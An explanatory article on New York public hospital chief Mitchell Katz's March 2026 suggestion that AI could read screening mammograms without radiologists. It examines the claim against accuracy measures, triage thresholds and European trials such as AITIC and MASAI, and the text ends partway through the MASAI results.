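# The claim by the head of New York's public hospitals that AI could replace many radiologists

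## What Katz said, and how mammograms are read today

Mitchell Katz is the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system and the largest municipal health system in the United States. On 25 March 2026, on a panel of hospital executives, he said that hospitals could already replace many of their radiologists with artificial intelligence (AI) if they challenged the rules that prevent it. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, scans and other medical images. Katz's main example was breast cancer screening, in which hospitals X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. An AI would examine each X-ray first, and a radiologist would look only at those it flagged as suspicious.

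Katz made several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. He claimed that the software is already good enough and that it could replace many radiologists, though reading breast X-rays is only part of their work. He also expected large savings and treated regulation as what was holding hospitals back.

### The panel of 25 March 2026

Crain's New York Business held the panel on a Wednesday and published its report the next day. Much of the detail in later coverage comes through *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, a trade article in Radiology Business that relays the Crain's report and adds a radiologist's reply.

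"We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Katz told the audience, "if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge." He pointed out that hospitals increasingly use AI to interpret mammograms (breast X-rays) and other X-rays. He saw a chance to widen access to breast cancer screening, and he spoke of "major savings" if AI read the images first and radiologists double-checked the abnormal results. Radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown.

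Katz then asked the other chief executives whether there was any reason not to push New York State to change its regulations so that AI could read images "without a radiologist". He was asking for a system in which no doctor would look at images the AI considered normal. An AI "first read" could also mean only that the software looks at an image before a doctor does, which would need no great change in the rules.

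David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network north of the city, replied that his system was already having great success with the technology. He called the AI "actually better than human beings" and said that, among women not at high risk, about 3 in every 10,000 of its normal results were wrong. In the published accounts, he did not say whether Westchester's radiologists still looked at the images the AI classified as normal, but Katz's question about the regulations suggests that they did.

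Sandra Scott, chief executive of One Brooklyn Health, agreed with Katz. "I'm in charge of a safety-net institution," she said. "It would be a game-changer." A safety-net hospital treats patients whatever their insurance or ability to pay, and usually has little money to spare. PoliticsNY lists three medical centers under Scott (Brookdale, Interfaith and Kingsbrook Jewish), though Radiology Business described her organisation as a small hospital.

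No one on the panel dissented. The following Monday, Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He also accused hospital administrators of being easily duped by AI companies and happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as the law allows it. The article gives no data to support his prediction of immediate deaths, but he was addressing what Katz proposed, while much of the later argument was about AI in medicine generally.

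Katz announced no programme. Accounts of the panel mention no pilot, start date, chosen product or number of posts, and he used the word "could". Coverage made the claim stronger as the story spread. Radiology Business's headline already described him as "ready to replace" radiologists. The OECD's *NYC Health + Hospitals CEO Proposes Replacing Radiologists with AI*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, includes a machine-written summary in which Katz announces his readiness. Science Times' *New York City’s Largest Hospital System Announces AI Is Ready for Radiology* (2026) treats the remark as a formal announcement by the hospital system.

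Some retellings also changed who said what:

- Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) gives Katz the words "better than human beings", which in Radiology Business' account are Lubarsky's.
- TechSpot prints as a direct quotation from Lubarsky a sentence about missed cancers that Radiology Business had partly paraphrased.
- Landes, in *America’s Largest Public Hospital System Says AI Could Replace Radiologists*, has a heading about a "$224 Million Bet on Machine Vision". The text under it describes the money as an investment in GE imaging upgrades, and Radiology Business' account of the panel has no such figure.
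- *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org, has all three executives open to replacing some other clinicians too, which Radiology Business does not report.

These accounts also don't support a version in which Katz gave a five-year forecast at a different conference. He said "at this moment".

Katz made his remarks on one panel in March, but most of the coverage is from April, so readers may think he made a second statement. Radiology Business (2026) reported the remarks on 31 March. The hospital trade magazine Becker's followed on 3 April, according to *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). On 6 April, Doctors Council (2026), the union of the system's physicians, said it would ask Katz to clarify what he meant. Los Angeles County's head of radiology responded to the same remarks at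 a professional meeting on 12 April, as reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

### Katz and his hospitals

Katz is an internist, a doctor who specialises in general medical care for adults. He ran San Francisco's health department for 13 years and then the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services, where he eliminated the deficit, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor-Elect Mamdani Renominates NYC Health + Hospitals President & CEO* (2025). New York first appointed him in 2017, and he has led its public hospital system since 2018. Zohran Mamdani, then mayor-elect, renominated him on 29 December 2025 and praised his financial management. Katz still sees patients at a public clinic on the Lower East Side of Manhattan. The evening before the Crain's panel, he introduced himself to a public meeting at Harlem Hospital as a practising primary care doctor, according to Katz (2026), in *Fiscal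 Year 2026 Annual Public Meeting*. Primary care doctors refer women for mammograms and receive the radiologists' reports, so he knows the service as a doctor who uses it as well as a manager.

The system he runs has 11 acute care hospitals, along with nursing homes, dozens of community health centers and an insurance plan. It treated 1,191,776 people in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, according to the City of New York's *NYC Health + Hospitals*, a chapter of the mayor's management report. About 65 percent of its patients are adults who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Income from patient care covered 76.9 percent of the system's expenses that year. In September 2026 a state council approved a merger with Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn that would add a twelfth hospital, but a court still had to agree, according to *Brooklyn's Maimonides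 Medical Center merger with NYC wins key approval* (Lewis, 2026).

The same city report gives screening rates that bear on Katz's hope for wider access. In fiscal 2025, 80.8 percent of eligible women among the system's primary care and gynecology patients had had a mammogram within two years. The share was 72.4 percent for the first four months of fiscal 2026, but the city had meanwhile raised the upper age limit from 70 to 74, so the drop doesn't show that screening declined. In both periods, most eligible women who already used these clinics had been screened, but the figures leave out women who never come to them.

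The city credits extra breast imaging capacity in its community clinics with helping to raise the screening rate, and it has set up a registry to find and contact patients who are due. Both measures help women get mammograms, a step that comes before the radiologist's reading. Reading can still be a bottleneck. Radiology Business reported research from the Neiman Health Policy Institute showing that the wait for an interpretation, across imaging generally, more than doubled over a decade. The researchers took this as a sign that the radiology workforce had reached capacity. An AI that cleared normal mammograms would probably shorten that wait, and money saved on reading could pay for more machines or outreach. In his reported remarks, Katz did not explain how he expected AI to bring more women in.

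### From the mammogram to the biopsy

American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. They read X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans of every part of the body, and write a report on each examination for the doctor who ordered it. A technologist usually takes the images. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, discuss difficult cases with them, and carry out procedures such as guiding a needle into a suspicious lump. Hall asked three radiologists about Katz's comment. Nicholas Galante of Radiology Associates of North Texas expected AI to free up time for hard cases and for talking to patients and referring doctors. Andrew Del Gaizo, who also works for the radiology software company Rad AI, expected the radiologist's role to change and offer new opportunities.

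Breast screening is one part of this work. A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, usually with two pictures of each breast. A woman who has found a lump gets a different, more thorough examination, which Katz's example does not cover. Many American centers now use tomosynthesis, also called 3D mammography, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer turns them into a stack of thin slices. The slices can reveal a cancer that overlapping tissue would hide in a flat picture, but they also give the radiologist more images to look through.

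The woman typically goes home before anyone reads her images. A radiologist later reads a batch of examinations, comparing each with the woman's earlier mammograms, if any, and looking for masses, distorted tissue, tiny specks of calcium and differences between the two breasts. Most women then get a letter with a normal result.

If something looks suspicious, the center calls the woman back for more tests, which is known as a recall. She has X-rays from other angles and often an ultrasound, and a radiologist examines the images. For most recalled women, these tests rule out cancer. The others have a biopsy, in which a doctor, often the radiologist, takes a small sample of tissue through a needle and a pathologist looks at it under a microscope. Doctors diagnose cancer from the biopsy because a mammogram can only raise the suspicion of it.

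Katz's proposal would change one step in this sequence, the reading of the screening mammogram. Radiologists would still handle recalls, ultrasounds, biopsies and all scans of other parts of the body. But screening mammograms account for a large number of images, nearly all of them normal.

### Measuring how well a mammogram is read

A person or a machine reading a mammogram can miss a cancer or flag a woman who does not have one. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram, 6 have a breast cancer that screening could find. These numbers are of the same order as those in American screening.

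| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Given a normal result | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader flags, here 5 out of 6, or 83 percent. Specificity is the share of cancer-free women the reader clears, here 899 out of 994, or 90 percent. The cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, is 5.

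Raising sensitivity tends to lower specificity. A reader could find every cancer by recalling all 1,000 women, or achieve perfect specificity by recalling none, but neither approach would be useful. A claim about one figure should therefore include the other. It should also make clear what each percentage is a percentage of. In the table, only one in 900 normal results is wrong, yet the reader has missed one cancer in six. Cancer is so rare among women without symptoms that almost any reader's normal results will nearly always be right.

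On the day of the reading, nobody knows that the woman in the lower left cell has cancer, and she gets a letter saying her result is normal. She may feel a lump months later. If doctors diagnose the cancer before her next screening, it counts as an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram and the reader missed them. Others were invisible or grew quickly afterwards, and no reader could have caught them. Interval cancers tend to have a worse outlook than cancers found by screening, so researchers watch their number closely. A hospital that let an AI clear mammograms would learn in the first week how much work it had saved, but it could need a year or two to find out how many additional cancers it had missed.

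### Two readers, one reader or none

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. If they disagree, the decision is made by a third radiologist or in a joint discussion. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads the mammogram and decides, which is called single reading.

AI can be used in either arrangement in two ways. In assisted reading, a radiologist reads the images with the AI's marks or score in view and remains responsible for the result. Many American radiologists already work this way. Stephen (2026) reported on the practice in *Local radiologists see AI as a second set of eyes*, for WXXI, a public radio station in Rochester, New York. According to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a commentary critical of Katz, roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some capacity. In autonomous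 reading, the AI reports an examination as normal and no radiologist looks at the images. Katz proposes autonomous reading for the women the AI clears and an ordinary reading by a radiologist for those it flags.

Under such a plan, if the AI flags a healthy woman, a radiologist looks at her images and can clear her in a few minutes. But if the AI clears a woman with cancer, the radiologist never sees her images. The radiologist can therefore improve on the AI's specificity but not its sensitivity, and the plan finds only the cancers that the AI flags and the radiologist doesn't wrongly dismiss. In return, the plan can save a great deal of labor. If an AI flagged the same 100 women as the reader in the table, the radiologist would read 100 examinations instead of 1,000.

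This is why evidence about one kind of reading does not automatically apply to the other. The blogger behind Boles Blogs objected to Katz on this point, arguing that the best trial evidence concerned radiologists working with AI, while Katz wanted AI working without them. The number of readers further complicates the comparison. A European programme can give one of its two readings to AI and still have a radiologist look at every woman's images, but an American hospital has only one reading, so giving it to AI would mean no radiologist looked at them.

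Marc Succi, a radiologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston and the third person Hall interviewed, compared the choice to flying. He said aircraft have long been able to fly more or less on their own, but he would still choose one with two pilots and AI over one with AI alone, even knowing the data. His main reason was that AI still makes critical errors, which trials can measure. But good trial results would not change the preference he described, and a hospital that wanted to stop having a doctor look at most mammograms would have to address the concerns of patients who share it.

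## How an AI clears a mammogram without a radiologist

To sort mammograms as Katz proposes, the software scores each one for how suspicious it looks and compares the score with a threshold chosen in advance. If the score is below the threshold, the woman gets a normal result. Otherwise, a radiologist reads her images.

### From the images to a score

A neural network, which is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules an expert wrote, scores the mammogram. Developers train it on hundreds of thousands to millions of mammograms so that it can tell normal images from ones that show cancer, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence Adds Level of Scrutiny to Johns Hopkins Mammogram Reviews* (2026).

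At the hospital, the network receives the files that would otherwise go straight to a radiologist, usually four pictures or the slices from a tomosynthesis examination. It then scores parts of the images. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) applied two systems to about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a commercial product, scores each breast from 0 to 100 percent and colors the suspicious areas once the score reaches 10 percent. A Norwegian research system highlights a square region in each picture, using green, yellow, orange or red in order of increasing risk.

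To clear a woman, the hospital needs a single score for the whole examination. One simple method is to take the highest score of any region or breast. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, which appears in many of the studies below, rates each examination from 1 to 10, where 1 means a low probability of cancer and 10 a high one (Imaging Technology News, 2022). The version that American hospitals use also sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk.

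Among the 5 percent of examinations that scored highest in Norway, almost nine in ten were false alarms, in women who didn't have cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues examined 120 of these false alarms and found that about 70 percent came from specks of calcium alone. Such specks were the main finding in only a quarter of the 120 high-scoring cancers they examined for comparison. Lumps with spiky edges made up 29 percent of the cancers and none of the false alarms. Katz's plan keeps a radiologist for the flagged examinations because many of the AI's false alarms are of a kind that radiologists can recognise.

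Earlier mammograms help radiologists dismiss false alarms. When the Norwegian reviewers had earlier images, they rated 93 percent of the false alarms as normal, compared with 58 percent when they had none. They knew that none of these women had cancer, which made it easier to dismiss a finding, but they knew this whether or not they had earlier images.

Software makes less use of earlier images than radiologists do. Only some products compare them with the new mammogram, and only for findings that already look suspicious on the new one, according to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*. A radiologist might catch a harmless-looking cancer because the spot wasn't there two years ago. The AI mostly misses such cancers, and if it is used as a filter, no radiologist gets the chance to notice the change. It is less clear how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence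 as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations in which giving one product the earlier images made no significant difference to its accuracy. Earlier images may matter little overall, or this product may not yet make good use of them.

### Choosing the threshold

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million examinations. The research teams chose their thresholds in several ways. Some kept the manufacturer's default, and others set a threshold using a separate set of mammograms with known outcomes. A Swedish team wanted to save labor, so it picked the score that would remove about half the examinations. An American team put safety first and used the lowest score that any cancer found by radiologists had received in a trial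 batch. One team tuned its threshold on the same mammograms it used for the test, which tends to make results look better than they would be in practice.

Raising the threshold saves more reading and lets more cancers through. A study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how steep the exchange can be. The researchers ran a commercial AI on 26,693 two-dimensional mammograms and used a state cancer registry to find out who had a diagnosis within a year. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives the results for two thresholds:

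| | Examinations flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI, flagging only elevated risk | 14.0% | 74.4% |
| AI, flagging intermediate and elevated risk | 41.8% | 94.0% |
| Radiologists | 7.2% | 88.6% |

The same software flags fewer cancers than the radiologists did at the first setting and more at the second. The second setting would leave radiologists with about 42 percent of the reading. It would be unworkable for deciding whom to recall, because nearly half of all women would have to come back for tests, but a filter only sends those examinations to a radiologist.

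Other researchers have worked out how many of the cancers that radiologists found would have been missed by a filter. The oldest figures here are from a 2019 feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* has a second set, and Yao and Chae give a result from the Norwegian study. The most recent American figures come from Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore, where radiologists read 24,520 tomosynthesis examinations in 2024 and 2025 while seeing Transpara's results. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*, reports how the AI had classified each group.

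| Source | Share of examinations a filter would leave unread | Share of detected cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* | 17% | 1% |
| | 47% | 7% |
| AuntMinnie | 60% | 0% |
| | 70% | 0.3% |
| | 80% | 2.6% |
| Yao and Chae (Norway) | about 70% | 2.7% |
| Allegretto (Johns Hopkins) | 61% | 4.7% |

The figures differ a good deal. The 2019 study used an early version of the technology and a set of examinations in which a quarter showed cancer, so it is weak evidence about ordinary screening. The Johns Hopkins share is 8 cancers out of 171, and two or three more or fewer would change it noticeably. Still, Johns Hopkins is the closest match to a New York hospital, with one radiologist per examination and recent tomosynthesis images. Its result is worse than the European ones at a similar workload.

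These percentages leave out cancers that the radiologists also missed, so they measure only the additional cancers a filter would miss, and the total is higher. A hospital has to decide how many additional misses it will accept to reduce the number of mammograms its radiologists read. It then has to check the filter's setting on its own patients, because scores from the same software can shift between sites.

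### Other ways to combine AI and radiologists

Katz wants to use the AI as a first filter. Two of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed tested this on examinations that radiologists had already read. In the American study, the filter would have lowered the cancer detection rate from 6.52 to 6.48 per 1,000 and recalls from 7.2 to 6.4 percent. In the Swedish study, which used tomosynthesis, detection would have fallen from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 and recalls from 3.6 to 2.8 percent. That is a loss of about one detected cancer in twenty, similar to the loss at Johns Hopkins. A simulation at WashU Medicine in St. Louis, run with the startup Whiterabbit.ai, resulted in fewer recalls and the same number of cancers found.

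Simulations like these assume that the radiologist would make the same decisions about the remaining examinations as before. But a radiologist who knows that the AI has flagged all of them may read them differently, and only a trial can measure that effect. In AITIC, the main trial of AI as a first filter, the workload fell by 63.6 percent while detection rose, according to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer.

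Some research teams have the AI clear the mammograms with the lowest scores, recall the women with the highest, and leave the rest to radiologists. Katz didn't ask for automatic recalls.

European programmes can also use the AI as one of their two readers and settle disagreements in the usual way. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and the AI found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women, and two radiologists found 4.50. When researchers in Munich simulated screening without the step for settling disagreements, counting a recall whenever either the AI or the radiologist flagged a mammogram, the recall rate rose from 13 percent to as much as 25 percent.

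Using AI as an extra reader saves no labor, but it can find cancers that radiologists missed. When the Swedish researchers added the AI as a third reader alongside both radiologists, cancer detection rose to 4.84 per 1,000. In a French study, an AI reread examinations that radiologists had already filed. This led to 183 additional recalls, and 12 of those women had cancer, Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reported.

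American hospitals mostly use the AI as an aid on the radiologist's screen. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes its software as a second opinion that doesn't replace the radiologist. The hospital says most centers charge women extra for such software, but it offers the software free so that no one misses out because of cost. Its article also cites national data in which facilities with such software find more tiny invasive cancers. But in the hospital's own study, detection went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 and recalls from 12.3 to 12.8 percent after the software arrived, and both changes could easily be chance.

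Across all their triage studies, Sossavi and colleagues calculated that AI found as many cancers as double reading, with 11 percent fewer recalls and 44 to 70 percent fewer initial readings. This is weaker support for Katz than it sounds, because their triage category is broad. It includes schemes with automatic recalls and the Swedish MASAI trial, in which at least one radiologist read every examination. Both can raise the detection rate and offset losses elsewhere. Most of the comparisons were also with two radiologists in Europe, and 11 of the 13 studies were not planned trials of the new arrangement.

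In guidance by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging accepts that AI could at least partly replace one reader where two read each mammogram. For tomosynthesis, the Society considers the evidence insufficient to recommend AI, though radiologists may use it as they read. It treats all current products as aids whose findings a radiologist may overrule. Under Katz's plan, nobody would be in a position to overrule a normal result.

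### Lubarsky's "3 times out of 10,000"

Lubarsky's figure is the share of Westchester's normal results that were wrong, among women not at high risk. Radiology Business did not report the details needed to judge it: which product the network uses, whether radiologists also read the images, where the figure comes from, and how long anyone followed the women afterwards.

The network's own announcements don't provide the missing information. In December 2025, WMCHealth (2025) announced a new 3D mammography machine from Hologic at its Kingston hospital but didn't mention AI. In the same release, it said a full-time breast radiologist would join the hospital in early 2026, so the network was adding radiologists at least at that site.

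Whether radiologists read the images matters most. If they do, as seems likely under current rules, 3 in 10,000 may be the error rate of the AI and the radiologist together. That would be a good result for assisted reading, but it wouldn't show how well the AI performs without a radiologist.

Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed may not be found until a year or two later, when the woman may have gone to another hospital. A count of these cancers taken too early, or from one hospital's records alone, would be too low.

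Even so, Lubarsky's figure isn't outlandish. The AI at Johns Hopkins put about 15,000 examinations in its low-risk group, and radiologists found 8 cancers there, or about 5 in 10,000. Interval cancers would add to that number. If 6 in 1,000 of the women in the UCLA study had cancer, about 6 in 10,000 of the AI's low-risk results were wrong after a year of follow-up, compared with about 7 in 10,000 of the radiologists' normal results. Lubarsky's figure is roughly half these rates. Excluding high-risk women or setting a cautious threshold would lower the AI's error rate.

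### A worked example on missed cancers

This calculation is the author's own and uses round numbers. Suppose 100,000 women have a screening mammogram and 600 of them have cancer. A machine that labeled every mammogram normal would be wrong 60 times in 10,000, so 99.4 percent of its results would be right even though it found no cancer. An error rate of 3 in 10,000 is one-twentieth of that, so an AI that achieves it is sorting the women by risk.

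Suppose this AI clears 60,000 of 100,000 women. At 3 errors per 10,000 women cleared, it would miss 18 cancers. A radiologist with 87 percent sensitivity who read all 100,000 examinations would miss 78.

Now the radiologist reads only the other 40,000. If the radiologist would have missed the same 18 cancers, the total number missed stays at 78. If the AI's misses and the radiologist's are independent, the radiologist would have found about 16 of the 18, and the total rises to about 94. In the worst case, the radiologist would have found all 18, and the total rises to 96.

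More realistic American figures change the result somewhat. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* reports 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women within a year of screening. The UCLA radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6 percent, and the Johns Hopkins AI put 61.3 percent of examinations in the low-risk group. The middle column keeps Lubarsky's error rate, and the last column uses the cancers that radiologists found in the Johns Hopkins low-risk group.

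| Per 100,000 women | Round numbers | American figures, Lubarsky's error rate | American figures, Johns Hopkins error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 600 | 720 | 720 |
| Missed if a radiologist reads everything | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Women the AI clears | 60,000 | 61,300 | 61,300 |
| Cancers the AI passes over | 18 | 18 | at least 33 |
| Missed if a radiologist reads only the rest | 78 to 96 | 82 to 100 | about 115 |

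These inputs come from different groups of women, and none is a national average. The rate of 7.2 is based on only 25 cancers, and the UCLA mammograms date from 2010 to 2019. But the last column, unlike the others, doesn't depend on a guess about whether the AI and the radiologist miss the same cancers, because radiologists found all 33 and a filter would have missed them all. Of the eight actual cancers behind the figure of 33, six were invasive and two were early cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

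The filter would also have prevented many false alarms. Johns Hopkins radiologists recalled 8.5 percent of the women in the low-risk group, or about 5,200 recalls per 100,000 women screened. They called back about 160 women for each cancer they found in that group. Reasonable people could disagree about whether avoiding needless tests is worth missing some cancers.

The example also shows why an error rate among cleared women can't establish that AI is "better than human beings". In the round-number version, a radiologist who read every mammogram and recalled 10 percent of the women would be wrong in about 9 of every 10,000 normal results. The AI's rate of 3 isn't directly comparable, because the radiologist's normal results include the difficult images that the AI passed on to someone else.

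A fair comparison would have the AI and a radiologist read the same 60,000 examinations. The AI called all of these normal, so it missed all 18 cancers among them. A radiologist could also miss all 18, or miss only 2, but could not miss more than the AI did. To show that AI is better, Lubarsky would have to count the cancers that the AI flagged and radiologists missed, as well as those that the AI cleared and radiologists would have caught.

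Studies that compare AI with radiologists on the same women have had mixed results. One AI system did better than 61 percent of 101 radiologists on nine collections of mammograms, according to Schiaffino and colleagues. In a German study, the average radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 93.4 percent, compared with 84.6 and 91.3 percent for the AI alone. Results were best when the AI cleared the normal cases and helped radiologists with the rest, with a sensitivity of 89.8 percent and a specificity of 94.4 percent, as AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reported.

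So a hospital might make up for the cancers a filter misses by finding more among the women it flags. In the round-number example with independent misses, the radiologist's sensitivity on the flagged examinations would have to rise from 87 to just under 90 percent. AI does detect some cancers that radiologists miss. *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which an algorithm identified about a third of the interval cancers on tomosynthesis images.

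Radiologists would still have to believe and act on the AI's marks, most of which are false alarms. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists could see the marks but did not find significantly more cancers than before. The 33 additional misses in the last column already account for whatever help the AI was giving them.

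## What trials of AI in breast screening have found

Four large European studies ran AI in working screening programmes, where researchers could see how radiologists behaved once it was in place. AITIC in Spain counted the AI's normal results as final, much as Katz proposed. The other three, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, mainly tested AI alongside radiologists.

### AITIC, the trial closest to Katz's proposal

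*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., 2026) reported on 31,301 women who had routine mammograms in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers handled each woman's examination in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the AI system Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 7 counted as normal, and no radiologist read the images. If the score was 8 or higher, two radiologists read them with the AI's help.

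Both strategies covered the same women, so differences between groups could not distort the comparison. The counts below come from OncoDaily's summary of the trial, *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Two radiologists without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
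| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, which cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent. Detection rose by 15.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 6.6 to 24.4 percent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

AITIC was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the results could rule out the new method being worse than the existing one by more than a preset margin, in this case 5 percent. The AI strategy passed easily on detection but failed on recalls, which rose by 14.8 percent. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 9.0 percent, was above the margin.

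About 220 more women came back for tests, and doctors found 30 more cancers. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, roughly the programme's usual ratio. A screening programme might well accept that ratio, but the strategy still did not meet the criterion the researchers had set.

In simulations, using AI to filter examinations had reduced recalls, but in Córdoba the radiologists recalled more women. This may have been because of the AI's marks, or because the radiologists knew that the AI had flagged every examination they read.

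#### Results for 2D mammograms and tomosynthesis

The benefits differed between the two kinds of mammogram.

| | 2D mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in radiologists' workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | little change |
| Change in share of women recalled | +1.3 percentage points | little change |
| Known cancers among the examinations the AI cleared | 2 | 9 |

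An increase of 1.6 per 1,000 among 17,333 women is about 28 cancers, so nearly all of the 30 additional cancers were found on 2D mammograms. Nearly all of the additional recalls also came from 2D mammograms. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across both kinds of mammogram, but only the workload results were.

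For a hospital that uses tomosynthesis, AITIC suggests that the AI strategy could cut readings by about two-thirds and find about as many cancers as two radiologists. This result still helps Katz's case, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that AI would find more cancers than doctors do.

#### The cancers the AI cleared

Radiologists in the standard strategy found 11 cancers among the 19,917 examinations that the AI cleared, or about 5.5 per 10,000, which is close to the rate at Johns Hopkins. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations. The rates were about 10 known cancers per 10,000 cleared examinations for tomosynthesis and 2 per 10,000 for 2D, with the number of cleared examinations of each kind estimated from the workload figures. Part of the gap could be chance, because there were only 11 cancers. The AI may also have been weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may have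 seen more in the slices and so caught more of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Most of the 11 cancers were hard to see. Only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer in 91 percent of these cases (10 of 11), according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). A radiologist reading alone, as American radiologists usually do, would on average have found about 6 of them.

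ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 11 cancers with 54 that the radiologists missed without AI. This comparison is too favorable to the product, because the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that the standard strategy found. The AI had cleared the examination in 11 of these cases and flagged it in the other 13, but the radiologists did not recall those 13 women. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favors the AI strategy.

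AITIC also tested two changes at once. Radiologists stopped reading the low-scoring examinations and had the AI's help with the rest. All of the gain came from the second change, since clearing an examination without a reading cannot reveal a cancer. A hospital could keep most of that gain by having radiologists read everything with the AI's help, as many American hospitals already do. Katz's plan would probably find fewer cancers than that arrangement, though it would save labor. In Córdoba, radiologists made 39,834 readings of cleared examinations to find those 11 cancers, or about 3,600 per cancer.

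#### Radiologists still read every examination

In AITIC, the radiologists in the standard strategy read all 31,301 examinations, including the ones the AI cleared, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The 11 women whose cancers the AI missed were diagnosed through that reading.

This protected the women, but it also means AITIC cannot show how many interval cancers autonomous reading would lead to. Every woman had the benefit of both strategies, so both had missed any cancer that doctors diagnosed a year later. Doctors had already treated the cancers that only the AI strategy would have missed.

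*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* fills part of the gap with data from 117,709 old mammography examinations, including interval cancers. It used the same version of Transpara as AITIC, which gave 80,136 of the examinations scores of 1 to 7. Among these, radiologists had found 32 cancers at screening, and another 61 appeared later as interval cancers. Together, these 93 cancers amount to about 12 in 10,000 examinations, four times the error rate that Lubarsky gave for Westchester, although his figure left out high-risk women. A filter would have added only 32 missed cancers, because radiologists had also missed the other 61.

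The researchers also ran a newer version of the software on the same examinations. It gave low scores to 80,483 of them, about as many as the older version did, but these included only 10 of the cancers found at screening, down from 32, and 67 interval cancers, up from 61. If the newer version does as well in practice, a filter using it today would miss far fewer cancers than the one in AITIC.

### MASAI and the test of interval cancers

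MASAI is the strongest study of AI in breast screening, because the researchers assigned women at random to AI-supported or ordinary reading and followed them for two years. When its final results appeared in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software was the same generation of Transpara as in AITIC, according to *AI software as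 a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In Sweden, one radiologist read a mammogram that scored 3, whereas none did under Córdoba's AI strategy.

The MASAI team published its results in three stages, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). In the first, a safety check covering about 80,000 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could just about have been due to chance. With all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29 percent increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists' workload fell by 44 percent.

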